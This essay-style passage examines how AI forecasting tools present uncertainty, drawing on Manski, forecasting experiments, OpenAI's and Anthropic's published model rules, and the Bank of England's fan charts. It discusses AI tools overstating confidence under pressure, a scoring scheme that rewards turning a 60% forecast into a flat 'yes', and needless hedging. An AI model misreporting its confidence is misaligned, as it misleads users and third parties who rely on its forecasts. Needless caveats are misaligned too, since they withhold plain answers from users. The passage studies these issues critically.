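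The economist Charles Manski made a similar argument about official forecasts in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), which criticizes analysts who make exact predictions from assumptions too weak to support them. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how bills would affect the US government's finances. In March 2010 it forecast that the health care legislation then before Congress would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over a decade. It gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond.

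Manski thinks analysts give exact forecasts because politicians and the public reward simple answers, much as raters reward confident chatbots. He retells a story, possibly invented, in which an economist gives President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski objects that people who believe an exact forecast have no reason to hedge their decisions or look for more information. A shop owner who believes a forecast of 100 coats, for example, has no reason to ask the supplier about a second delivery. This is an argument about how people ought to decide, and it doesn't show that people given a range decide better.

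Experiments suggest that the gain from showing uncertainty is often small. Ranges didn't help Goodwin and colleagues' production planners, and probabilities saved Burgeno and Joslyn's students very few points, though both studies used conventional forecasts, not a chatbot's. Some users, such as a buyer with twenty years in the coat trade, also already know how much sales vary and don't need a reminder every week.

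People also learn to ignore routine hedging. If an AI hedges every answer and is wrong 20% of the time, the hedges don't help readers find the errors. Users seem to find routine hedges annoying. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the change to user feedback in its *Model Release Notes*.

This is a good argument against stock phrases such as "all forecasts are uncertain", but a weaker one against ranges. Vivalt found that language models' ranges were generally wider on the questions where they made larger errors. Someone who sees "95 to 105" one week and "60 to 220" the next therefore has a reason to keep reading the ranges.

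There is little reason to expect users to abandon a tool because it adds a short range. Ranges didn't put people off in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, although the advice there came from statistical models and people.

In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft suggests using rounded numbers or words such as "about" when a system may make mistakes, because overly precise numbers can inflate users' expectations. This is simpler than giving a range but doesn't replace one. If the forecast is "about 100 coats", the owner still won't know that customers could want 220.

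### Refusing to overstate confidence

A user who agrees to do without a range can't agree on behalf of others who will read the forecast. For example, an owner might persuade a tool to call sales of 200 coats "certain" and paste the reply into a loan application. The lender would then rely on a false claim of certainty that it never asked for.

Giving in also makes the tool's record harder to interpret. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an Issues in Science and Technology article about human experts, argues that decision-makers need to know how confident an expert is and how far to trust that confidence. They can learn the second only by comparing explicit statements with what later happened. Suppose half of a tool's "95%" forecasts are sound, and the other half are 80% forecasts that it raised under pressure. The events it calls 95% likely will then happen about 87.5% of the time, and the tool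 will seem overconfident even to users who never pushed it.

The best objection to training tools to resist these demands is that a tool may misjudge its own uncertainty. The ranges in Qin and Andriushchenko's test were too narrow, so a tool that keeps its range when challenged may be keeping a wrong one. But a user who demands certainty wants an even narrower range, which would make this error worse. The objection is a reason to correct the ranges using past results and to listen to users who think they are too narrow.

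Some overstatement of confidence could improve decisions, as it did in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments with advice drawn from earlier participants. But the benefit may not last, since Li and Steyvers found that people who get feedback learn to discount an overconfident AI.

Losing users is a more serious risk here than with ranges. People tend to prefer overconfident human advisers until they can see the advisers' records, so a tool that keeps answering "60%" could lose customers to one that answers "yes". A company that trains its tool to keep giving probabilities therefore has a commercial reason to publish the tool's forecasting record.

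A tool that resists these demands can still write confident prose. An owner who wants to motivate the staff can ask for a speech with the line "We're going to sell 200 coats this winter." The tool can write it because the number is a target, but it should refuse to present 200 as its forecast.

### What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them, and the lowest-ranked are guidelines, which a model can drop if the context suggests that the user wants something else. One guideline is that models should express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and OpenAI lists predictions of the future as one cause of uncertainty. By default, it wants models to use everyday language such as "I think" and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. For uncertain quantities, it wants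 them to use round numbers and, where suitable, ranges.

Only explicit instructions can override two stronger rules. One forbids lying, which OpenAI defines to include withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The other forbids flattery, so a model shouldn't change the facts in its answer because of the user's phrasing or views.

These rules come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removing outdated guidance for older kinds of model. OpenAI listed no change to the rule on percentages in its summary of the revision, but said it had also made small edits that it did not list.

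Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) to train Claude. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to volunteer relevant information by default. They also warn against needless caveats and vague answers given to avoid controversy. The Decoder quotes the constitution's instruction to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

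Neither company guarantees that its models follow these texts. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent gaps between the rules and the models' behavior.

### Where the rules conflict

A user who says "Just give me one number" may not know what that leaves out, so the rule about following the user's format conflicts with the rule against misleading omissions. Leaving out a range of 95 to 105 coats isn't misleading. But if one season in five could bring demand for 220 coats, that probably changes what the owner should order. A sensible reading of both rules is to give the number alone by default and add one short warning when the missing information would probably change the decision.

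OpenAI's default against giving percentages suits forecasting badly. A user who asks "Will the bill pass?" hasn't explicitly asked for a probability, so under that default the model should answer in words such as "probably". Readers disagree about what such words mean and can't compare them with a threshold for acting. A company that builds a forecasting tool can override the default, but someone who asks an ordinary chatbot gets an answer in words.

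OpenAI's ranking of outcomes is also hard to apply. From best to worst, it runs: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't fix how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's answer has a chance p of being right. Then

confident answer: 4p
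hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

A confident answer scores better than a hedged one whenever p, the probability that it is correct, is above 50%, so the model does best by turning a 60% forecast into a flat "yes". If a confident wrong answer instead loses 4 points, the confident answer scores 8p − 4 on average, which is better only when p is above about 83%. Both scoring schemes follow OpenAI's order. A proper scoring rule avoids the problem for forecasts because a model whose estimate is 60% does best by stating 60%.

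In one of OpenAI's examples, a user claims they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side in a debate. In the approved reply, the assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin and answers "YES". The user gets an answer and can see that it has no basis. A forecasting tool could likewise tell a user who demands a verdict, "If you need a yes or no, yes, but the probability is only 55%."

The rules differ most when the company that runs the tool demands certainty. OpenAI places developers' instructions above users', and an explicit instruction from either overrides its rule against lying. A company could therefore tell the model to present every forecast as certain, although OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies. Askell and colleagues treat honesty as a nearly absolute rule. They let companies restrict what Claude discusses, but not make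 it deceive users in ways that damage the users' interests.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing its forecasts as distributions, called fan charts, in 1996 and did so for more than two decades. For each future quarter, the committee responsible for the forecast chose the most likely inflation rate, how wide the uncertainty around it was, and whether inflation was more likely to be above or below that rate. The shaded bands together covered 90% of the probability. Manski has cited these charts as an example of how official bodies can show uncertainty.

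In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and his report came out in April 2024. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes his judgement that the charts "have weak conceptual foundations" and "receive little attention from the public", and should be dropped. One difficulty was that the main forecast assumed interest rates would take the path financial markets expected, which the Bank might not intend to follow, so readers might not know exactly what the probabilities referred to.

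Bernanke advised the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast, publish alternative scenarios and summarize the risks more briefly. He didn't recommend replacing fan charts with a single confident number. investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024) lists a more qualitative treatment of uncertainty among the proposals. MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts* reports that the Bank accepted all of them. Before the review appeared, Today in the Markets reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had said the biggest change would be a move away from fan charts.

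In February 2026 the Bank of England still published a central forecast for inflation, but its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April gave three scenarios for inflation over three years. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, pointed out in his speech *Central reservations* that the report had nothing that could be called a central forecast.

Scenarios can explain what would drive inflation up or down, but without probabilities they don't help someone whose decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a pension fund should buy protection if there is more than a 20% chance that next year's inflation will be above 4%. If the fund has only three scenarios, with inflation at 2%, 3% and 5%, it can't tell whether to buy. Nor can anyone check whether the scenarios are well calibrated.

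The Bank of England has become more open about its errors, which partly makes up for this. Bernanke recommended that its staff identify significant forecast errors and their sources, and the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January, evaluates past forecasts for that purpose. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from academics, market economists and analysts, who are still discussing the change to the charts. Some of them also discussed whether the Bank should publish its committee's preferred path of interest rates.

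The case is evidence against giving every reader the same chart by default, since Bernanke found that the public paid little attention to the Bank's chart. It is weaker evidence against giving ranges in a chat, because the Bank had to publish one chart for everyone, while a chatbot can ask the owner of a coat shop about costs and then give the probability that matters for the order. For readers who do need a distribution, the Bank's new format may be worse than the old one.

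### Three policies a developer could choose

| Policy | Reply to "just one number" | Reply to "say it's certain" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast includes a range | The number and the range | The same number and range | Regular users stop reading the range, or leave |
| The range is on by default, and users can switch it off | The number alone | Depends on whether the switch also covers confidence | The users who switch it off are the ones who needed it most |
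| No default range, but the tool never overstates its confidence | The number alone | The same number, at its real confidence | Users take a bare number as near-certain and commit too much |

The first policy protects people who don't know what to ask, and it is easy to check. But users see the range whether or not it matters, and the fan charts suggest that many would ignore it. A developer could test this by tracking users' decisions over their first hundred forecasts. If the width of the range stops affecting those decisions, the policy has failed.

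The second policy suits people who know the spread or need a single figure for a form. But a manager could turn the range off for a whole team, who might never know it existed, so the switch should apply to only one person and stay visible. A developer could also compare the decisions of people who turn the range off with those of similar people who keep it. If the first group loses much more, the convenience isn't worth the losses.

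The third policy requires the least of the user. But Rathi and colleagues' results suggest that readers may take a plain "100 coats" as a confident forecast, even though the tool never described it that way. Training a model to be firm could also teach it to ignore new facts along with pressure, so a developer should count how often it fails to change its forecast when a user brings real evidence.

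The second and third policies work best together. Users should be able to switch off the range, since that mainly affects their own convenience. They should not be able to change the stated confidence, because that would affect the forecast's accuracy and everyone who later reads it. When the range is off and the distribution is lopsided enough to change the decision, the tool can add a short warning, such as "100 coats, but one season in five could need 220." Reading it takes about two seconds for a user who wants only the number. If experiments showed that people don't read these warnings, or order no better with them, the developer should drop them and ask users about costs instead.
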